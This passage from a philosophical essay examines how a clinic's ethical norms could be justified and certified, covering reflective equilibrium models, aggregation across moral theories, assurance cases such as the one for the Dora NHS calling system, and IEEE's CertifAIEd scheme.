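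The derivation also leaves a lot undecided. A doctor who warns a patient's neighbour interferes with the patient, but if she keeps quiet, she fails to help the neighbour. Smith says the weights of the reasons vary from case to case and are almost certainly vague. He suggests making them more precise by reflection and, where that fails, by adopting social rules. So someone who accepts every step would still need another way to choose between the clinic's possible norm sets.

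### Reflective equilibrium

The usual method is reflective equilibrium, which Rawls named and most moral philosophers use, whether or not they call it that. We start from our considered judgements, those we make when we know the relevant facts, aren't frightened or upset, and have nothing to gain from the answer. We then look for principles that account for these judgements. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, we revise one of them, and continue until they agree.

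The judgements can be about a single case, a norm or a whole set of norms. Suppose the clinic's owners are confident that the deaf patient has a fair complaint. They think the newest nurse has one too, but only about her three burdens taken together. They try the principle that a norm is acceptable if nobody has a strong objection to it alone. It accounts for the deaf patient's complaint but not the nurse's, so they change it to cover the total burden the norms place on each person. The new principle implies that the receptionist, who has taken on several extra duties, may have a complaint too. The owners hadn't noticed this, and they must either change her duties or explain why her case is different.

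People who only make their starting views consistent reach what Rawls called a narrow equilibrium. For a wide equilibrium, they must also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from subjects such as psychology and economics. Rawls doubted that anyone could ever fully reach a wide equilibrium. Even people's firmest convictions are provisional fixed points, which they may later give up.

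Rawls thought people could do all this without first deciding what moral claims are. Smith objects that some people have good reason to be confident in their answer to that question. If that answer conflicts with their moral beliefs, ignoring it leaves their beliefs incoherent.

### Turning the method into a formula

Critics often complain that reflective equilibrium is too vague to test. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, responded with a model of the narrow version that a computer can run. It scores a combination of commitments $C$ and theory $T$, given the initial commitments $C_0$, by

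$$Z = \alpha_A\,A(C,T) + \alpha_S\,S(T) + \alpha_F\,F(C, C_0).$$

Account, $A$, is how well the theory matches the commitments. Systematicity, $S$, is higher when fewer principles have more consequences. Faithfulness, $F$, is how much of the initial commitments survives. Each is at most 1, and the weights add up to 1. The computer finds the best theory for the current commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeats this until nothing changes. Beisbart and colleagues prove that the score never falls and the process always ends.

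Their main example has seven abstract sentences. Here is one way to give them a meaning:

1. Always let competent patients decide for themselves.
2. Always do what is most likely to save the patient's life.
3. Competent patients may refuse cosmetic surgery.
4. Competent patients may refuse life-saving treatment.
5. Give life-saving treatment to competent patients who ask for it.
6. Staff may lie to a competent patient to improve her chances of survival.
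7. Treat unconscious patients whose lives are in danger.

Sentence 1 implies 3, 4 and 5 and rules out 6. Sentence 2 implies 5, 6 and 7 and rules out 4. Suppose the owners start by accepting 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are inconsistent. With the weights that Beisbart and colleagues chose (0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness), the best theory is sentence 1 alone, and the score is 0.982. The owners then accept sentence 1 and reject 2 and 6, which raises the score to 0.998, and the process stops.

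This result depends on the weights. If we swap the weights of account and faithfulness, the owners accept sentence 1 but also keep sentence 2, and the process ends with the contradiction still there. The general idea of reflective equilibrium doesn't determine the weights, so someone has to choose and defend them.

The same starting point can also lead to different results. If the owners begin by accepting sentences 3 to 7, sentences 1 and 2 do equally well as theories. The computer breaks ties at random, so the clinic could end up either always respecting patients' decisions or always trying to save their lives.

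### Do different starting points converge?

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, used the model to find out how often this happens. Freivogel ran simulations on 13,000 randomly generated sets of logical relations among seven sentences, with two random starting points for each. Only full equilibria counted, which have the highest possible score and a theory that implies all the commitments and nothing else. About half of the 26,000 starting points led to at least one full equilibrium, and 77 percent of those led to exactly one.

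Two people with different starting points agreed much less often. In 2,444 pairs, each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium, and the two equilibria were the same in only 648 of those pairs, or 27 percent. But the process brought people closer. Only 7 percent of the pairs of starting points were compatible, meaning that someone could consistently accept both, compared with 31 percent of the pairs of results.

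Freivogel also tried every possible starting point for 30 of these sets of relations. Typically, about 870 starting points led to full equilibria, but to only about 22 different ones. This is good evidence against the complaint that the method lets people justify any combination of views. The result is less reassuring about individual norms, because in all 30 cases, every sentence was part of some full equilibrium and so was its negation.

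These figures don't predict how often real people will agree. Colleagues at a clinic have more in common than two random lists of sentences, and they can talk to each other, which the model doesn't allow. Freivogel suggests that people who reach very different equilibria should see that as a reason to doubt that they have finished. But agreement may be hard to reach. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built another model, in which every individual is certain to reach an equilibrium. They found it surprisingly difficult for a community to settle on a small number of equilibria.

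### Mistakes that fit together

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath raised a more serious problem in 2010. Someone might calmly and confidently judge that we are morally required to kill people at random. The definition of a considered judgement doesn't exclude this, and if the person's other beliefs fit with it, they could still hold it at the end.

The formula behaves the same way. If the owners start with sentence 2 and everything that follows from it, including that staff may lie to patients and that patients may not refuse life-saving treatment, they score a perfect 1 and change nothing. They also score 1 if they start with sentence 1 and its consequences, so the score doesn't show which clinic is right.

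Defenders reply that people should judge the method by the whole process, not by its starting point. In a wide equilibrium, the believer in random killing has to face every relevant argument and theory, and few such beliefs would survive that. This helps with ordinary prejudices. For example, an owner who thinks poor patients are dishonest may learn that they pay their bills as reliably as anyone else. But someone who values killing for its own sake needn't be wrong about any facts.

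Another reply compares this person to a scientist who is determined to deny climate change but still follows every procedure. We don't usually blame the scientific method for that scientist's conclusions. The comparison is only partly convincing, because other scientists can point to measurements that the denier must explain away, and it's disputed whether ethics has anything equivalent to those measurements.

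We could instead exclude bad judgements from the start. Smith would admit only judgements that reflect some sense of values such as freedom, equality and respect, which he thinks his argument about agency supports. This filter excludes the random killer, but only for people who accept that argument. For everyone else, the filter is another standard that needs support. Defenders of Rawls's method also object that we should choose such filters during the process, not before it.

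T. M. Scanlon's reply seems the best. He says we can accept that someone has carried out the method conscientiously without accepting that their conclusions are justified. We can look for the point where their reasoning diverged from ours and ask who made the better decision there. Accepting this reply means giving up the claim that equilibrium is enough to show that a standard is right. The method can still show that a standard has a problem, as it did when the owners' first principle failed to account for the nurse's complaint.

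Even careful people can be inconsistent in ways they don't notice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, who found that the order and wording of cases influenced professional philosophers' judgements, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. The clinic's owners could at least consider their hard cases in more than one order and see whether their answers change.

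### Norms that pass under several theories

If nobody can show which moral theory is right, the clinic might certify only norms that pass under several of them. Suppose it tests three norms. The first is that patients book by telephone only. The second is that staff never pass off a dummy pill as a real drug. The third is that staff lie to a violent visitor about where a patient is. The verdicts might be:

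| Norm | Utilitarian | Kantian | Contractualist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone bookings only | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| No disguised dummy pills | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Lying to a violent visitor | Pass | Fail | Pass |

The utilitarian here thinks that disguised dummy pills would relieve more suffering than they cause, the Kantian follows Kant's own strict view of lying, and the contractualist sides with the deaf patient. Each norm passes under two of the three theories, but each theory rules out one norm. A certificate that each norm has majority support would therefore be accurate, even though nobody who accepted any one of the theories could endorse the whole set. The partners' votes had the same pattern, although staff can easily obey these three norms together.

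Requiring unanimity would rule out all three norms. That may be too cautious, since rejecting a norm also has consequences. Without the third norm, a receptionist may not know what to tell a violent visitor. The clinic would also have to check the whole set against each theory, not just the individual norms.

The result also depends on which theories the clinic consults. If it adds a second version of utilitarianism that gives the same verdicts as the first, the norm about dummy pills no longer has a majority. Agreement between theories is also weaker evidence than it looks, because philosophers have adjusted all of them to fit many of the same judgements. If a utilitarian and a contractualist both condemn selling patients' records, their agreement may mainly show that neither would have kept a theory that allowed it. Similarly, Norman Daniels argued that in reflective equilibrium, a background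 theory gives a principle no further support if it rests on the same judgements the principle was meant to explain.

### Weighing theories by credence

A majority vote treats a theory we find plausible and one we nearly reject as equals. We could instead weight each theory by our credence in it, which is how probable we think it is, and choose the option with the highest expected moral value. Suppose the owners give 60 percent credence to a utilitarian theory and 40 percent to a contractualist one, with these invented scores for two ways of taking bookings:

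| | Utilitarian score | Contractualist score | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone only | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Telephone and text | 8 | 2 | 5.6 |

Telephone-only bookings win, but the contractualist theory's units have no fixed size. We could multiply its scores by 10 without changing what it approves, and the second option would then win by 12.8 to 6. Any multiple above 1.5 would reverse the result. To compare the options, we need to weigh a serious objection from one patient against an hour of waiting spread over many, and the two theories don't share a unit for that.

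One suggestion is to rescale every theory so that its best option scores 1 and its worst scores 0. Telephone-only bookings then win by 0.6 to 0.4. But suppose somebody mentions a third option, abolishing bookings, which scores 0 on both original scales. The utilitarian scores for the first two options become 1 and 0.8, and the contractualist scores remain 0 and 1. Telephone-only bookings still get 0.6, but telephone and text now wins with 0.88. Nobody wanted to abolish bookings, so it's odd that mentioning it changes the clinic's choice. Rescaling also makes a trivial preference under one theory count as much as an urgent one under another.

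Theories with absolute prohibitions are even harder to include. If lying is infinitely bad on one theory, then even a 1 percent credence in that theory outweighs everything else, and the receptionist must tell the violent visitor the truth. If we give lying a finite score, we are no longer weighing the theory that its defenders hold. Error theory causes less trouble because it ranks no option above another, so it does not affect the comparison, however likely we think it is.

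The owners could avoid these problems by following whichever theory they find most probable. But they would then ignore the deaf patient's objection, even though they see a 40 percent chance that it is decisive. Whichever method they choose, they need reasons for preferring it and for their credences.

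## What would a certificate have to state?

The clinic's owners can't prove their standard is right, but they can state it and let readers decide how much weight to give it. The deaf patient should also be able to learn from a certificate what the inspector checked and whether anyone thought about people like her.

Engineers already have a format for this, called an assurance case. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has some property, usually safety, in a particular setting. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 after the Windscale fire of 1957. Regulators set goals, and operators had to show how they met them.

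A case begins with a top claim and divides it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. Part of the clinic's case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The norm set meets the owners' standard at this clinic | The claims below | The standard is the right one |
| Nobody could reasonably reject the confidentiality norm | Interviews with patients and people they might threaten | The exception for threats stays in force |
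| Staff can obey all the norms | A solver's check of each situation | The list of situations is complete |
| The norms have acceptable results | A year of records from several clinics | Staff go on reporting errors |
| The norms together overburden nobody | Rotas and interviews with staff | Nobody takes on new duties |

Each norm would have its own row, and the last three rows would cover the whole set. The assumptions matter as much as the evidence, because a solver's proof about obedience is worth little if the inspector overlooked a situation.

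### A template for ethics

In *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) extend the method from safety to ethics. Their top claim is that using a particular AI system for its intended purpose and in its intended setting will be ethically acceptable. Following Scanlon, they count the use as acceptable if nobody it affects could reasonably reject the decision to deploy the system.

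An argument about justice directly supports the top claim. It has to show that the system fairly distributes benefits, risks and limits on people's autonomy. Separate arguments cover each of these in detail, and a further argument about transparency is meant to ensure that people have the information to judge the other arguments.

Kaas, Porter and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics in conversation*, tried the template on Dora, an AI system that telephones patients for routine consultations, for example after cataract surgery. Twelve trusts in Britain's National Health Service had commissioned it. The branch about autonomy has five subclaims, and the team reached these interim conclusions:

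| Subclaim | Patients | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Dora doesn't unduly nudge people | Some change how they speak on the call | Uncertain |
| It doesn't deceive or misinform them | Holds | Holds |
| It uses facts they would think relevant | Holds | Holds |
| They can give informed consent | Limited, though staying on the line implies some | Generally not, because their employers decide |
| They can intervene | They can end the call | They can at the start, but less once calls are under way |

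The last row involves a trade-off. A hospital gains a lot from having Dora call 80 patients at once, but it loses much of that gain if a clinician must be able to step into every call.

To finish the branch, somebody has to decide whether these limits on autonomy are "undue". Kaas and colleagues left this question open for clinicians, noting that clinicians already have little say over the procedures they follow. This doesn't settle the question, because they may already have too little say. A certificate would have to state which limits the certifier accepted and why.

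For the justice argument, the team then looked for people who bear only risks, who get little benefit and no compensation, or whose autonomy the system unduly limits. Assuming its earlier conclusions were correct, it found no clear case. But it worried that clinicians might take the blame for decisions they couldn't control, and suggested that hospitals clarify who is responsible. It also suggested letting patients choose a call from a person.

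Three of the study's six authors worked for Dora's developer, and the workshops had not yet included patient representatives. The exercise drew attention to risks to clinicians that had received less consideration than risks to patients. It therefore seems useful for finding problems, but it is much weaker evidence that no serious objection remains.

In 2025 Habli and colleagues made the template one part of a larger safety argument, alongside parts on AI models and the systems that contain them. *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) builds on that argument to study general-purpose AI in safety-critical settings. It is not certain that safety cases make anything safer. Habli and colleagues report critics' complaint that robust evidence is lacking, and acknowledge that a case can become mere paperwork. The review that followed the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft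 highlighted this danger.

### When separate certificates combine

The template covers the use of one system. A clinic with many norms also needs a way to combine the arguments for each norm. Engineers have a similar problem when different teams build the parts of a machine, and one solution is assume-guarantee reasoning. Each team states what its part needs from its surroundings and what the part will do if those needs are met. The separate results apply to the whole machine only if every part's assumptions hold once the other parts are running.

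Here are simplified certificates for four of the clinic's possible norms:

| Norm | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Patients book by telephone only, unless they can't use one | Anyone who can't use a telephone can book at the desk without delay | Calls take at most five hours of the receptionist's seven-hour day |
| The receptionist books for anyone who can't use a telephone | She has at least an hour a day free from other duties | These patients can book at the desk without delay |
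| Patients may complain anonymously | A manager investigates anonymous complaints before acting on them | Patients can complain without giving their names |
| The clinic suspends staff as soon as a complaint arrives | Patients sign their complaints | Patients get immediate protection |

The two booking norms work together. Calls leave the receptionist two free hours, she needs only one for the desk, and her work there meets the condition that the telephone rule assumes. The two complaint norms don't work together, because each removes a condition that the other needs. By comparing their certificates, an inspector can now find the harmful interaction described earlier before a nurse loses a month's work. The earlier repair, which limits immediate suspension to signed complaints, makes these norms compatible.

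There is a trap even in the pair that combines. Suppose that when the desk service fails, relatives ring on patients' behalf the next day, and the extra calls leave the receptionist no time for the desk. Let $T_d$ mean that calls stay within five hours on day $d$, and $D_d$ that the desk works properly that day. The certificates then establish

$$T_d \rightarrow D_d \qquad\text{and}\qquad D_d \rightarrow T_{d+1}.$$

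Both statements are true even if calls take up every hour and the desk never works. To conclude that the norms work every day, the clinic also needs to show $T_1$, that calls stay within the limit on the first day. Each good day then leads to another. One day's illness could interrupt this sequence. These certificates don't ensure that the clinic would recover, so it needs a plan for extra help.

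In Porter and colleagues' template, one part of a case can use an "away goal" to cite a claim that another part defends. Somebody still has to check that the claims match. If the telephone rule depends on booking "without delay" and the other certificate guarantees only that patients can book eventually, the link fails.

As with the three benefits, checking pairs isn't enough. Suppose the clinic adds the norm that staff answer every message the same day, which takes two hours of the receptionist's time. Calls and desk work together take six hours, calls and messages seven, and desk work and messages three. Any two of the norms fit into her day, but all three take eight hours, which is more than she has. The easiest remedy is for every certificate to state how many hours of her time its norm takes, so that the inspector can add them up.

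### How many combinations to check

Twenty norms form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 1,048,576 subsets in all. An inspector who spent one minute on each subset, working without breaks, would need almost two years.

The claim that staff can obey the norms doesn't require this. If they can obey all twenty in every reachable situation, they can obey any selection of them, because removing a norm only removes a restriction. One check of the full set in each situation is therefore enough. Claims about the norms' results do require it, since the telephone rule becomes unfair if the receptionist's duty lapses. But if the clinic can be sure that seventeen norms will stay in force and only three might lapse, the inspector has only $2^3 = 8$ combinations to assess.

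Separate domains also save work. Suppose the norms fall into four groups of five, on records, bookings, complaints and hygiene:

| | Twenty norms that may all interact | Four separate groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 190 | 40 |
| Triples | 1,140 | 40 |
| Subsets | 1,048,576 | 128 |

The inspector can now finish in a little over two hours. The saving depends on showing that the groups are separate, meaning that norms in different groups never compete for the same person's time or change each other's effects. The inspector would also have to add up burdens across groups, since the same nurse may bear a burden from each group.

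Giving the norms fixed priorities helps staff obey them. In each situation, the inspector starts with the highest norm and works down the list, keeping each norm that staff can obey along with those already kept and setting aside the rest. This takes at most twenty steps per situation. It always leaves staff something permissible to do, provided that each norm can be obeyed alone or is set aside when it can't be. But a norm near the bottom may be set aside so often that it protects nobody.

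Adding a twenty-first norm creates 20 new pairs, 190 new triples and 1,048,576 new subsets in all. If the norm belongs to only one group of five, it creates 5 pairs, 10 triples and 32 subsets. A norm that affects two groups requires more checking because it joins them into one group of eleven. An inspector would then have 2,048 subsets to check, up from 64 when the groups were separate.

When the clinic adds a norm, it can keep its results for the old combinations if the facts behind them haven't changed. It has to check the new norm's assumptions, every old assumption the norm could make false, and totals such as the receptionist's hours. It also has to check whether the norm makes new situations possible. Listing each assumption with the certificates that rely on it would make this much quicker.

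### Why certificates should expire

The clinic's staff and patients will change even if its norms never do. In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) say that a system is in equilibrium when its norms align with its members' values. They don't expect equilibrium to last, because members come and go, people's priorities shift, and new technology or laws affect the norms. One of their examples is a vaccination requirement that stays in force after a pandemic ends.

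Compliance rates can hide this drift, since people may follow a norm out of fear of punishment rather than because they accept it. Ajmeri and colleagues therefore propose indices of misalignment for individuals, for groups (taking account of minority values) and for changes over time. They also describe two thresholds, one at which changes in people's values lead to the norms being revised and one at which the norms lastingly change people's values.

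The paper is a research agenda and gives no formulas for the indices. Nobody has yet formalised the thresholds, so a clinic can't look up the point at which its certificate should lapse.

Norms may change people's values, which also makes renewing a certificate harder. After ten years of telephone-only booking, patients may object less simply because they have stopped expecting anything else, though booking would be just as difficult for the deaf patient. A clinic that renews its certificate should therefore re-examine the burdens its norms impose, as well as ask people whether they still accept the norms.

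For now, the clinic can base its warning signs on its own assumptions. In the medication example, formal warnings reduced harm only if staff still reported more than 25 percent of errors. If staff now report 35 percent and the figure falls by two points a month, it will reach the limit in five months, and a one-year certificate will be out of date for its last seven. It's safer to set an expiry date and name the events that end the certificate early. Porter and colleagues suggest something similar for an imaginary robo-taxi service, where the council would publish air quality data and reconsider the service if the air became worse than an agreed level.

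### What IEEE certifies

Certifiers can examine how people designed something, the product they made, or the norms that govern its use. Passing one of these tests doesn't mean passing the others. A careful team can still make a biased product, and the norms for using a good product can be bad.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also publishes technical standards, has done much of the work on certifying the ethics of AI. *Ethically Aligned Design*, the background to this work, is a long guide from the IEEE Global Initiative built on eight principles, including human rights, transparency and accountability. It does not necessarily represent IEEE's official position. The guide says designers should first identify the norms of the community where a system will operate, and it is meant to guide standards and certification for systems that "provably"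 improve society's well-being.

The certification scheme that IEEE now runs, called CertifAIEd, makes a more limited claim. It covers products in four phases:

1. The company and the assessors agree on the product's ethical scope, complexity and impact.
2. They work out its ethical risks and the criteria that apply.
3. The assessors compare the product with those criteria, using the evidence the criteria require.
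4. IEEE issues a mark stating that the product conforms.

IEEE also certifies individual professionals, whose training covers transparency, accountability, privacy and algorithmic bias. Neither certificate covers a set of norms like the clinic's handbook. The clinic could seek one for its deposit software, but patients would need to know what the assessors meant by bias, because the software generally can't equalise every measure of fairness between groups.

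A mark of conformity shows that a product meets certain criteria, but not that they are the right criteria. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists adherence to recognised standards among the grounds people give for arguing that AI is safe. That argument also needs the premise that whatever meets the standard is safe enough. *E-LENS* (2025) proposes basing certification decisions on an ethics assurance case. If the certifier published the case, outsiders would at least have an argument to examine.

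The wording on a label matters too. A product can carry the words "assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd" after a basic review by a licensed individual, though IEEE states that this review doesn't meet the requirements for certification. Many customers will miss the difference. IEEE has also issued assessors with two-year authorisations, but customers can't tell from that limit when to stop relying on an assessment.

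### Who may certify, and who can object

Companies pay $499 a year to list an assessed product in IEEE's registry, and $2,999, less the listing fee, to upgrade it to full certification. An assessor who fails too many products may lose customers. Payment by the company doesn't make an assessment wrong, and companies also pay for audits of their accounts, but a public body could reduce the pressure to pass products by collecting the fees and choosing the assessor.

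The certificate should also state what the assessment excluded and who chose to exclude it, so that others can scrutinize the choice. If the clinic and its assessor agree to examine only how well the telephone line works, the certificate can be accurate and still leave out everyone who can't use the line.

Porter and colleagues want the people most at risk to be properly represented when a group weighs benefits against burdens. They also want an independent person present, such as an ethicist, because otherwise those with "the most powerful voices and the deepest pockets" may dominate. Software can make it easier to take part. *Fair by design* (2024) describes an open-source tool for building ethics cases. The people affected can use it, although its main users may be developers.

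Under Porter and colleagues' definition, an objection defeats the top claim only if it is reasonable. This restriction is sensible, since someone will object to almost anything, but it gives a lot of power to whoever decides which objections are reasonable. The clinic's owners and a certifier they pay both have an interest in that decision, so appeals should go to someone who neither wrote the norms nor certified them.

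A published argument gives objectors something definite to challenge. The deaf patient can challenge the certificate for the telephone rule without refuting contractualism, by showing that she waited two days to book at the desk when the certificate assumes no delay. The clinic must then restore the service, change the rule or withdraw the certificate. Better records from the desk won't resolve the objection of a utilitarian who rejects the owners' standard, and the certificate should mention that disagreement.

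The clinic also has to decide what happens while it considers an objection. If any complaint suspended a norm at once, a person with a grudge could suspend the duty to warn, just as they could get a nurse suspended under the complaint rules. But if the clinic changed nothing until the appeal ended, the deaf patient might miss months of appointments. It could accept her text messages in the meantime, which would cost little and put nobody else at risk.

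People outside the clinic also need a way to object. The neighbour whom a patient threatens may never have heard of the clinic's confidentiality norm, so someone else may have to object for her.
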